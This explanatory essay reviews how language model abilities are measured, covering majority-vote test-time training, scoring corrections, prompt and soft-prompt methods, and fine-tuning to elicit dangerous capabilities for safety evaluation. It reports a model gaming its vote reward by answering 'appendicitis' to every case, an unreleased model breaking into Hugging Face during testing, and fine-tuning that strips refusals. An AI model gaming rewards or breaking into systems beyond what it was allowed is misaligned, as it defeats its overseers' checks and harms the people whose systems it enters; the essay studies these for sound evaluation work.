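In the second row, the program rewards all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. In the third row, the majority is also wrong, but the program correctly gives 0 to the five scattered wrong answers. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". At the start of their training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME questions, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

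That 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. Training subtracts the question's average reward from each response's reward. In the third row the average is 2/8, or 0.25, so each response of 24 gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every other response, including the correct one, gets −0.25. The model therefore becomes more likely to answer 24, although most of the rewards were correct.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a question with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a response is correct and m the number of responses. They define

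b = e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

The vote is wrong with probability at most b if ρ is above 1/2, and at least 1 − b if ρ is below 1/2. With 33 responses, b is about 0.07 for both ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, so the vote is wrong at most about 7% of the time in the first case and at least about 93% of the time in the second. With 65 responses, the second figure rises above 99%. Without outside labels, a tester generally can't tell the two cases apart, because a strong majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

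### Scores after the preparation

The preparation raised the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both tests. MathQA is multiple-choice, so Wang and Heckel rotated the options in the labelled example to keep models from learning to answer with one particular letter.

The choice of labelled example changed a model's MATH500 score by less than one point across the three examples tested, whereas the choice among four fine-tuning datasets had changed it by more than 16 points.

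Under direct evaluation, fine-tuned variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model, but most reasoning models lost their lead after this preparation. Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

Part of the gap may also have closed because the scores before and after preparation were measured differently. The earlier scores come from the papers that introduced the models, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves, with one prompt and one length limit. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the reported MATH500 scores were 0.6% for the base model and 50.0% for a fine-tuned version called Oat-Zero. After preparation, they were 40.5% and 46.3%. The base model's gain is good evidence that 0.6% badly understated its ability. But Oat-Zero's score fell by almost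 four points, either because the test conditions differed or because the extra training did some harm.

For each clinical case, the model chooses among four diagnoses using the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, along with diagnostic criteria. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors.

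The clinical cases also show why the first stage is necessary. When Wang and Heckel skipped it for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Identical responses to a question all agree with the majority and get the full reward, so the model could maximize its reward without reading the case. Someone who looked only at the rewards would have thought training was going perfectly. The model's accuracy was 25.0%, because the score is an average over the four diagnoses and it got only one of them right.

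The preparation takes less time than fine-tuning on a large dataset. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, direct evaluation took 19 minutes. The two training stages added 15 and 92 minutes, bringing the total to 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation. Fine-tuning on two large collections of mathematics problems took 10 hours, or about 32 times as long as direct evaluation once testing is included. A smaller dataset would narrow that difference. The voting method doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs can look quite different and voting does little to identify which is right.

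### Overfitting to the test questions

A model trained on the test questions without their answers can still memorize its own votes. If most of those votes are right, its score on these questions could rise without any improvement on new ones.

Wang and Heckel checked for this by splitting MATH500 at random into two halves of 250 questions. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on one half and tested them on both. Each model scored about the same on the two halves, with scores on the held-out half only slightly lower overall. What the models learned therefore also helped on questions they had not trained on.

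However, Wang and Heckel made the second-stage updates in this check a fifth the size of those in their main MATH500 runs, because there were fewer questions. Larger updates might have produced more overfitting. They also report this check only for mathematics, not for the clinical cases, where a model without the first stage collapsed.

Even equal scores on the two halves would leave the main question open. Like Chen and colleagues' near-zero gap, they would not reveal leaked test questions or a shortcut that works on both halves. They also would not show whether the model already had the ability or acquired it from the practice.

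Dubey used a stricter design to compare training on test text with training on other text from the same source. For BERT and GPT-2, the two copies of each model then learned the task from the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and were tested on the same questions, so an uneven split can't distort the comparison as it could if one half of MATH500 were harder than the other.

Training on either kind of text raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Using the test's own text instead of other text changed the average by between −0.4 and 0.5 points, with no consistent direction. The result was the same for Mistral 7B, which Dubey tested without labelled examples, and for GPT-2 when he deliberately trained it too long.

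Dubey repeated each experiment many times with different samples of data. If he had drawn only one sample for each of the 25 tasks, he would have had about a 47% chance of finding an apparently significant bias in either direction. A single random split of MATH500 may therefore also be too little evidence, although the agreement across several models strengthens it.

Dubey's results don't cover the voting method, which gives a model feedback on what to answer, not just on what the questions look like. He also warns that either kind of text may raise the benchmark score without improving performance elsewhere.

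Zuo and colleagues offer some evidence against that worry for the voting method. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its scores also rose substantially on the others they tested. But training on the MATH-500 questions with votes worked nearly as well as training on them with the correct answers. A score from this method is therefore not comparable with an ordinary test score, even though nobody gave the model the answers.

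### Sharpening and corruption

A vote over a model's own answers identifies only the answer it already gives most often. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution of answers. This helps where the model's confidence matches its correctness and reinforces its mistakes elsewhere.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared the share of correct responses to each problem early in training with the share at the end, for three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The table shows three of their six categories.

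| Category | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 70% | At least 60% | 44.5% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower | 21.6% |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% | 0.7% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains are "largely an illusion of learning". By their count, training corrupted 31 times as many problems as it taught.

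That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the definition of "learned" is much stricter than the definition of "degraded". A problem that went from 20% to 90% would be classed as "marginal stable" rather than "learned", together with problems that hardly changed. The starting figure is also an average over the first three checkpoints, so quick early improvement could count as initial ability.

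The results for Llama-3.2-3B, which contribute much of the degradation, are also hard to reconcile. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded, and accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 63 points, which alone should have lowered overall accuracy by about 34 points. The remaining problems could have added back at most about 20 points, given how the other categories are defined. Yet Lin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Either the two sets of figures measure different things or one of them is wrong.

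The stronger models degraded less. On MATH-500, performance degraded on 13.8% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Some corruption therefore seems to occur, but how much depends heavily on the model.

Once a wrong answer becomes highly probable, further training rarely changes it. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95% probability. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer.

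Chance in the first few votes can determine which answer wins. In a simulation of one question where the two leading answers were close, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. Training could therefore make small differences between models look large. If one model gives the right answer 55% of the time and another 45%, training may push the first towards 100% on that question and the second towards zero, or the reverse.

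Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, object to analysing each question separately, because a training step adds up the changes from many questions and applies them to the same parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a step, a question's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes on different questions pushed the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the changes from correct answers shared a direction. Wilson and colleagues estimate that this shared direction starts to dominate at about 50 questions per step.

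To see whether the model could correct itself, they trained Qwen3-4B by majority vote on one set of problems and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After training, the model got 13 of them right, about three times as many as resampling the original model would give. It had apparently learned something from the training problems that helped on others, which sharpening its answers to each problem separately could not do.

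Training with correct answers still worked better than training with votes. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with votes, and to 84.5% after training with correct answers.

This defence applies less well to Wang and Heckel's preparation. They used four questions in each step, far below the estimated 50, while Wilson and colleagues used 256. Wilson and colleagues also warn that errors may accumulate when a model is trained on the same questions repeatedly. Wang and Heckel's second stage had 300 steps of four questions, drawn from 60 AIME questions, so each question would have come up about 20 times.

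Sharpening is acceptable if the aim is to measure what a model could already do. A base model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts has shown most of the relevant ability, and making it consistent arguably gives a fairer score. But if training only sharpens the model, its score afterward should not exceed the accuracy of the original model's majority answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the majority answer from 64 responses per question was right 66.4% of the time. After Zuo and colleagues trained the model, its responses were right 83.4% of the time on average.

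Better answering habits may explain part of the difference. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones may have been cut off before giving an answer. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points. This suggests that the training did more to help the model use mathematics it already knew than to teach it new mathematics, though it doesn't rule out some learning.

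### Fit between model and task

If the preparation mainly uncovers existing ability, it should work best for models that already have some. Wu and colleagues tested this idea in *Mirage or Method?* by measuring how well a model fits a task before training. Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If c of n sampled responses are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

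where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the second row of the shirt example, three of eight responses are correct, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or 64%. The model can often solve the problem, even though its majority answer is wrong.

Wu and colleagues then used the voting method to train two models on three tests, including Operation (reasoning problems) and SynLogic (logic puzzles).

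| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8% | 62.1% | 32.5% | 41.2% |
| Operation | 27.2% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 83.6% |
| SynLogic | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The three gains of more than 20 points all came where the model's pass@k was already high before training. Leaked questions don't explain all three gains. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 40.2% of the time, which suggests it had seen many of them. It never did this with Operation questions, where it gained 28 points.

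When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen with random rewards on a separate set of mathematics problems, its MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. Training on a single problem raised it to between 58.7% and 65.2%, depending on the problem, and training on the full set with correct rewards raised it to 71.0%. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain from them must have come from abilities the model already had. This supports Wang and Heckel's view that one labelled example can uncover existing ability, at least for Qwen models in mathematics.

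On SynLogic, Qwen scored between 0.8% and 2.4% after training on one example, only 10.2% after training with random rewards, and 42.6% after training with correct rewards. Even a good initial fit did not guarantee a gain. On a set of counterfactual reasoning problems that Wu and colleagues classed as a good fit for both models, training by vote on other puzzles lowered Qwen's score by 0.9 points and Llama's by 3.2.

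The dependence on fit gives the voting method an advantage over fine-tuning on a large labelled dataset, because voting is less likely to teach a model a task it could not do at all. But it also makes low scores hard to interpret. Qwen's 1.8% on SynLogic could mean that it lacked the ability, or that its initial answers were too poor for voting to help. The 42.6% it reached with correct rewards doesn't rule out either explanation, because that training could have taught it how to solve the puzzles.

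## Reducing the mismatch without changing the model's weights

Fine-tuning and the voting method change a model's weights. A tester can instead leave the weights alone and change the wording of the items, the scoring rule or the prompt. This can't damage what the model learned in pretraining, but it can still introduce new information, because several of these methods use labelled examples whose answers may influence the score.

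### Rewriting the items

The simplest remedy is to rewrite each test item to look more like text the model has seen, which requires no training data. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced LAMA, did this by turning database entries into sentences with a missing word. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) used a compact notation for algorithmic puzzles given to models trained from scratch. For pretrained models, it removed extra spaces, replaced special markers with ordinary numbers, and added equals signs to show which object belonged to which variable.

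Base models and instruction-tuned models may need different wording. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives instruction-tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. This suits each kind of model, but a difference in their scores could come from the wording. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) avoids that problem by giving both kinds the same unfinished sentences.

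A score on rewritten test items measures what the model can do with that wording, without any influence from fine-tuning examples. But wording that seems natural to a person may still not suit the model. When Cao and colleagues tested the language model BART on which languages people speak, its scores ranged from 0.22% to 71.94% across prompts with the same meaning.

Software that restricts a model's replies to the permitted answers also requires no training, but it can reduce accuracy. In tests by Sakai and colleagues, it lowered one Japanese model's accuracy on commonsense questions from 78.3% to 20.2%, which is close to chance. The model's instruction tuning had included some of the benchmark's tasks, so the model may have learned to answer in a form that the software did not allow.

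### Correcting for length and prior probability

Cloze scoring avoids lettered options, but plain probabilities favour short answers. A model assigns a probability to each token in an answer and multiplies them together, so every extra token makes the total smaller. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for testing base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, compared four ways to score an answer a to a question q:

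- no correction: ln P(a | q)
- correction for tokens: ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- correction for characters: ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- correction for prior probability: ln [P(a | q) / P(a | u)]

Here u is the word "Answer:" without a question before it. The last formula is the logarithm of the ratio from the earlier mouse example, and it is positive when the question makes the answer more likely.

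The correction for characters divides the natural log of an answer's probability by the answer's length in characters. For example, suppose the question is "What is dry ice made of?" and a model gives "water" a probability of 0.02 and "frozen carbon dioxide" 0.0001. Without the correction, "water" scores higher. Counting the space before each answer, as OLMES does, the answers have 6 and 22 characters. Their corrected scores are −3.91 / 6 = −0.65 and −9.21 / 22 = −0.42, so the longer, correct answer scores higher.

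These corrections require no training, but the tester has to choose one. Gu and colleagues tried all four with 15 base models. The correction for prior probability was best for every model on OpenBookQA and for none on ARC Easy. This fits the results of Holtzman and colleagues, who had found a large gain on OpenBookQA and a large loss on ARC Easy. OLMES fixes one method for each benchmark, partly based on these results. Choosing the best method separately for each model would have raised average accuracy by at most about one point on any benchmark, so the choice could favour particular models only slightly.

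A correction can also raise a score for an irrelevant reason. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by the number of characters slightly helped some models only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". OLMES therefore uses no correction on BoolQ. None of the corrections fixes the scoring of options such as "none of the above", because the model scores each option without seeing the others.

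### The OLMES rule for choosing a format

Cloze scoring works better for weak models and the multiple-choice format for strong ones. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU throughout its pretraining. For about the first 400 billion tokens, it did no better than guessing in the multiple-choice format, although cloze scoring already showed progress. Later, its multiple-choice score kept rising while its cloze score levelled off. On ARC Challenge, the fully trained Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% in the multiple-choice format and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

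OLMES therefore tests every model in both formats and reports the higher score. It also standardizes the wording of the prompts and provides five solved examples for each benchmark.

The test format can greatly change how two models compare. On a public leaderboard that used cloze scoring for ARC Challenge, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6% for the same models in the multiple-choice format, so the gap grew from 0.8 points to 11.

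Taking the higher score is fair in that each model gets its better format, but it can mean comparing scores from different formats. Under OLMES, Llama 2 7B scores 54.2% on ARC Challenge with cloze scoring, while Llama 2 13B scores 67.3% with the multiple-choice format. In the leaderboard's cloze scores, the larger model leads by only 6.3 points. Some of its 13-point lead under OLMES may therefore reflect greater skill with lettered options, though cloze scoring may also hide real differences in knowledge.

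Choosing the higher of two scores also adds a small upward bias, because one score is sometimes higher only by chance. If true accuracy is 50% in both formats and the errors are unrelated, the average bias on 1,000 questions is about 0.9 points.

The current successor to OLMES is *olmo-eval* (2026), software from the same institute, Ai2, for testing a model repeatedly during development. It reports each score with a standard error and the smallest difference that a tester could reliably distinguish from noise, and it can compare two checkpoints question by question. Testers can change the settings, so its scores don't necessarily follow the 2024 rule. For example, one sample configuration runs ARC Challenge only in the multiple-choice format, with three solved examples.

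### Solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the tester wants. "Paris is located in ___" could correctly end with "France" or "Europe", but a few examples that pair cities with countries show that the tester wants "France". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats such examples as a way to clarify a query rather than to teach the model. Sakai and colleagues cite earlier research that describes using examples as a search for the best prompt that works no better than fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

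The examples leave the weights unchanged, but they can still influence the model's answers. If four of the five have the answer A, the model may favour A on the test. OLMES uses examples chosen by hand from each benchmark's training split, partly to balance the answers. The score shows how well a model does after seeing a few solved items, so it may reflect a little learning from them.

### Searching for a better prompt

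A tester with more labelled data can use it to choose the prompt. For each type of fact in LAMA, Jiang and colleagues collected Wikipedia sentences that contained both the subject and object of a known fact, and turned the words connecting them into prompts. They produced more prompts by translating existing ones into German and back. They then measured each prompt's accuracy on a separate set of training facts, about 950 for each type.

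They either used the most accurate prompt or combined the predictions from many prompts, with weights fitted to the training facts. The table shows their best results on LAMA.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| At least one prompt gives the right answer | 52.6% | 56.1% |

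Simpler or more common wording often helped. For questions about religion, replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised accuracy by 60 points.

These gains fit Jiang and colleagues' view, mentioned earlier, that a score from one prompt is only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. If a model gives the right answer to at least one prompt, it must contain the fact, so a better prompt brings the bound closer to the true amount. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) also found that models hold more knowledge than the best single prompt reveals.

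The last row of the table is not a reliable lower bound, because a model given dozens of attempts will sometimes guess correctly. It is also unclear whether a model "knows" a fact that only one prompt can elicit. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact, which means the model can reproduce it in some context, from knowing it, which means the model can recall it regardless of the question's phrasing or direction.

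The lower-bound argument assumes that the prompt doesn't supply any of the answers, but Jiang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. They calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that common answers such as "French" counted no more than rare ones. By this measure, the weighted combination improved BERT-base by only 3.8 points, from 22.8% to 26.6%, compared with 8.5 points by the ordinary measure. The search may therefore have favoured prompts that elicit common answers, although the researchers point out that they fitted the weights to the ordinary measure.

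A tester can at least avoid choosing a prompt because it happens to do well on the test. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) tried four prompt styles and up to 20 solved examples with each model, chose the best setting on validation data, and used only that setting on the test set. Choosing on validation data does not help if the same answers are common in both sets.

### Prompts that learn the answers

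A language model converts each input token into a vector, or list of numbers, before processing it. A tester can insert extra vectors that match no word and, keeping the model's weights frozen, adjust them until the model gives the right answers to training examples. Researchers call these vectors a soft prompt.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained a soft prompt for each type of fact in LAMA, using 800 facts that were not in the test. Their method, OptiPrompt, raised BERT-base's accuracy to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for a sequence of ordinary tokens.

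The lower-bound argument implies that BERT had stored at least 48.6% of the facts. Zhong and colleagues doubted this because the training facts contain patterns that also hold in the test. A rule that always gave the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3%. A simple classifier that also used the words in each name scored 24.6% without any language model. It learned, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

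To find out whether prompts could learn such patterns, they repeated the training with a BERT whose parameters were all random. Like Hewitt and Liang's random labels, this control removes any contribution from pretraining, so the network's correct answers must come from the training facts. The table shows results on a slightly smaller set of LAMA facts.

| Method | Pretrained BERT-base | Random BERT-base |
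|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 51.9% | 19.8% |

The soft prompt got as many correct answers from the random network as full fine-tuning did, mostly by making the network give the most common answer regardless of the name. For native languages, always answering "French" was right 60.1% of the time. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't remove the overfitting objection, because the prompt itself can store patterns from the training data.

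The difference between 50.8 and 19.9 could understate what the pretrained model knows, because it may know some of the facts that the random network gets right by default. It could also overstate it, because the pretrained model may be better than a random network at exploiting the training data. AutoPrompt found no useful prompts for the random BERT, but for the pretrained one it found prompts for six types of fact that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about what position a person held.

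Readable prompts can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues' search changed "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___". Adding "a" raised the share of questions BERT answered with "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, although "bishop" was the correct answer to only 27.3%. BERT's accuracy on these questions rose from 8.0% to 16.1%, but this may reflect how often "bishop" is correct more than what BERT knows.

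Zhong and colleagues then divided the test into easy facts, which a model without BERT's full pretraining could predict from the training data, and hard facts, which were the rest.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompt | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt improved on the original prompts by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. The gain on hard facts is better evidence of hidden knowledge, though some of those facts may also follow from patterns that the controls missed. OptiPrompt also sometimes introduced errors. BERT completed the original prompt "Snowdon is located in ___" with "Wales", but with OptiPrompt it answered "Antarctica", the most common answer in that category. On questions about capitals, where no answer is common enough to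 be a good guess, the original prompts did better than OptiPrompt.

### Ten vectors and 80 training steps

Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, use soft prompts to teach models a benchmark's answer format. They train ten vectors for about 80 steps on roughly 640 examples from the training split, then put the vectors in front of every test item. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors contain roughly 42,000 numbers in total, and training them takes about a minute and a half.

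Erkan's post about the paper for the AI company Aleph Alpha includes a GSM8K problem about seashells as an example. A base model correctly calculates the answer, 16, but doesn't write it after the "####" that the scoring program requires. It then repeats the question, answers 8 and continues in a loop. With the trained vectors, the model writes "#### 16" and stops.

The researchers argue that so little training can teach the format but not new knowledge. To check this, they tested seven models on seven datasets and measured two things separately:

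- Knowledge accuracy ignores the format. On multiple-choice tasks, it depends on which option the model finds most probable. On open-ended tasks, another language model checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the reply.
- Format-following accuracy ignores whether the answer is right.

Format-following rose to between 90% and 100% after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and 80 on open-ended ones. Knowledge accuracy stayed flat. For multiple-choice tasks, this is good evidence that the model had not learned new answers, because learning them should have improved how it ranked the options.

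The evidence is weaker for open-ended tasks. A model that loops may give several answers, and the check counts the reply as correct if any of them is right. After training, the model gives one answer and stops, so it has fewer chances to be right. Its knowledge accuracy could stay flat even if it got better at solving the problems.

Other studies give some support to the argument from small capacity. Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* reported that a model using a soft prompt trained to detect duplicate questions was 3.2 points more accurate on a related paraphrase test than a fully fine-tuned model. This suggests that soft prompts overfit less than full fine-tuning. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) found that soft prompts of up to 64 vectors did not help small Pythia models predict the kind of text they had trained on.

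But a shortcut may need very little capacity. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 20,000 takes less than 15 bits of information, and always giving that word can score 60% on a test where it is much more common than any other answer. One version of Zhong and colleagues' method used five vectors for each type of fact. Together they contain 3,840 numbers, less than a tenth as many as the ten vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model.

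The short training is probably a better safeguard than the small number of vectors. Zhong and colleagues trained on 800 examples ten times over, while Erkan and colleagues used about 640 examples in total. Also, no single answer is correct very often on benchmarks such as GSM8K, so a soft prompt would gain little there by favouring one.

A soft prompt can also change how a model solves problems. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports one trained to make a model imitate a version of itself that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The prompt removed 86.8% of the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities on 200 worked solutions, and had removed 78% after 40 updates. Written instructions in the same position removed at most 2.1%. With the soft prompt, the model more often questioned or checked an intermediate result before continuing.

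These figures measure similarity to the other model, not accuracy, and the original model may already have been able to check its work. Even so, brief soft-prompt training can clearly affect more than the layout of an answer. Looking at the vectors doesn't reveal what they do, because 84% to 100% of them were still closest to the word they started from.

Erkan and colleagues also report that base models' scores with soft prompts predict how the models rank after further training, such as instruction tuning, better than their scores with ordinary prompts do. However, they note that ordinary prompts gave scores near zero on many benchmarks, so the software ordered tied models alphabetically. A more demanding comparison would rank the untuned models by knowledge accuracy, which already ignores format.

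A tester could check whether the vectors teach only the format by training them on a different subject, like the football questions in the earlier biology example, and seeing whether the score rises as much. Training vectors for a randomly initialized model would show how much common answers alone could raise the score. Erkan's post describes neither control, though both would be quick when each training run takes a minute or two.

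## Fine-tuning to estimate the most a model could do

Any ability a model gains from fine-tuning is a source of error in a test of what it learned in pretraining, but it can be part of what a tester wants to measure when estimating how dangerous the model could become after someone adapts it. If criminals could make a model good at breaking into computer systems with a few weeks of fine-tuning, it makes little practical difference whether the model had the skill before.

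Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore look for the highest score a determined person could reach with a model. Zhang and colleagues measured potential by giving every model the same fine-tuning, but these evaluators may try many recipes on one model and keep whichever works best.

### When an underestimate costs more

Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards to any model that could score 60% on a test of hacking skill. A new model scores 40% without further training but would score 65% after fine-tuning. If the developer relies on the first score and publishes the model's parameters, other people can fine-tune their own copies, and the developer can't take the parameters back. If the developer relies on the second score and it exaggerates the model's skill, the developer delays a release or pays for safeguards it didn't need.

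False alarms can be expensive too. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggests that the right response to a worrying score will often be to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive precautions (METR, 2024).

Underestimating what a model can do can lead to a security breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

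How much fine-tuning matters depends on who can change the model. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download. If a company offers a model only through a website and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, testing the released version with good prompts and tools is more relevant. Even then, someone might steal the parameters, which is one of the threats METR's protocol covers.

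Ability gained in fine-tuning should also count only if others could add it. A developer with secret data may reach a score that no attacker could match. And if the training data contains all the dangerous knowledge, an attacker who has that data may not need this model. Evaluators can check this by fine-tuning an already public model on the same data. If it reaches the same score, releasing the new model adds little danger.

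### What guidance and regulation ask for

In AI evaluation, elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra computing time or fine-tuning. METR's 2024 example protocol divides the tasks into a development set and a test set. Evaluators improve the model's performance on the development set, then score it on the test set. They can write more tasks for training to avoid overfitting the model to the development set.

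Under the protocol, the evaluators have done enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score on the test tasks. Someone should also read the records of failed attempts, because a software fault or a badly written task may have caused the failure.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets similar expectations for companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes the risk of underestimating what a model can do. It lists fine-tuning as one method, alongside prompts, tools and computing time. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. For an open-weight model, those people can usually fine-tune it, so a test without fine-tuning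 would rarely meet this standard.

The code defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities in order to measure the full range of capabilities that someone could likely attain. This definition does not distinguish between uncovering an ability and teaching it, a distinction that was the central problem for Talmor and colleagues. But the code still calls for signatories to keep test data out of training, for example by using separate training and test splits. They must also add a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, partly in case the tests failed to bring out everything the model could do.

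The chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signing is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, and the Commission starts enforcing it on August 2, 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has capability thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, quotes a passage that treats the result of any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound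 on those capabilities.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still using the thresholds on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The threshold therefore concerns what the model can do under favourable conditions, which may be more than it does for an ordinary user.

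### OpenAI's test of its open-weight models

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that testing such models should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

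They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the High threshold, and with three open-weight models from other developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning raised the model's score on the hardest hacking puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, but it still scored below o3. Every model scored zero in the simulated computer networks unless it received hints.

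OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not advance them much.

Some of the gain in biology came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on one set of long-answer questions because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. A refusal can hide an ability just as an unfamiliar format can. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested a copy they had trained only to stop refusing. Any improvement in the fully fine-tuned model over this copy must come from the rest of its preparation, such as the biology training or better use of the web.

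Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it would under equal treatment, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little danger. The comparison doesn't show whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a High or Critical level even if each one looked like a small step.

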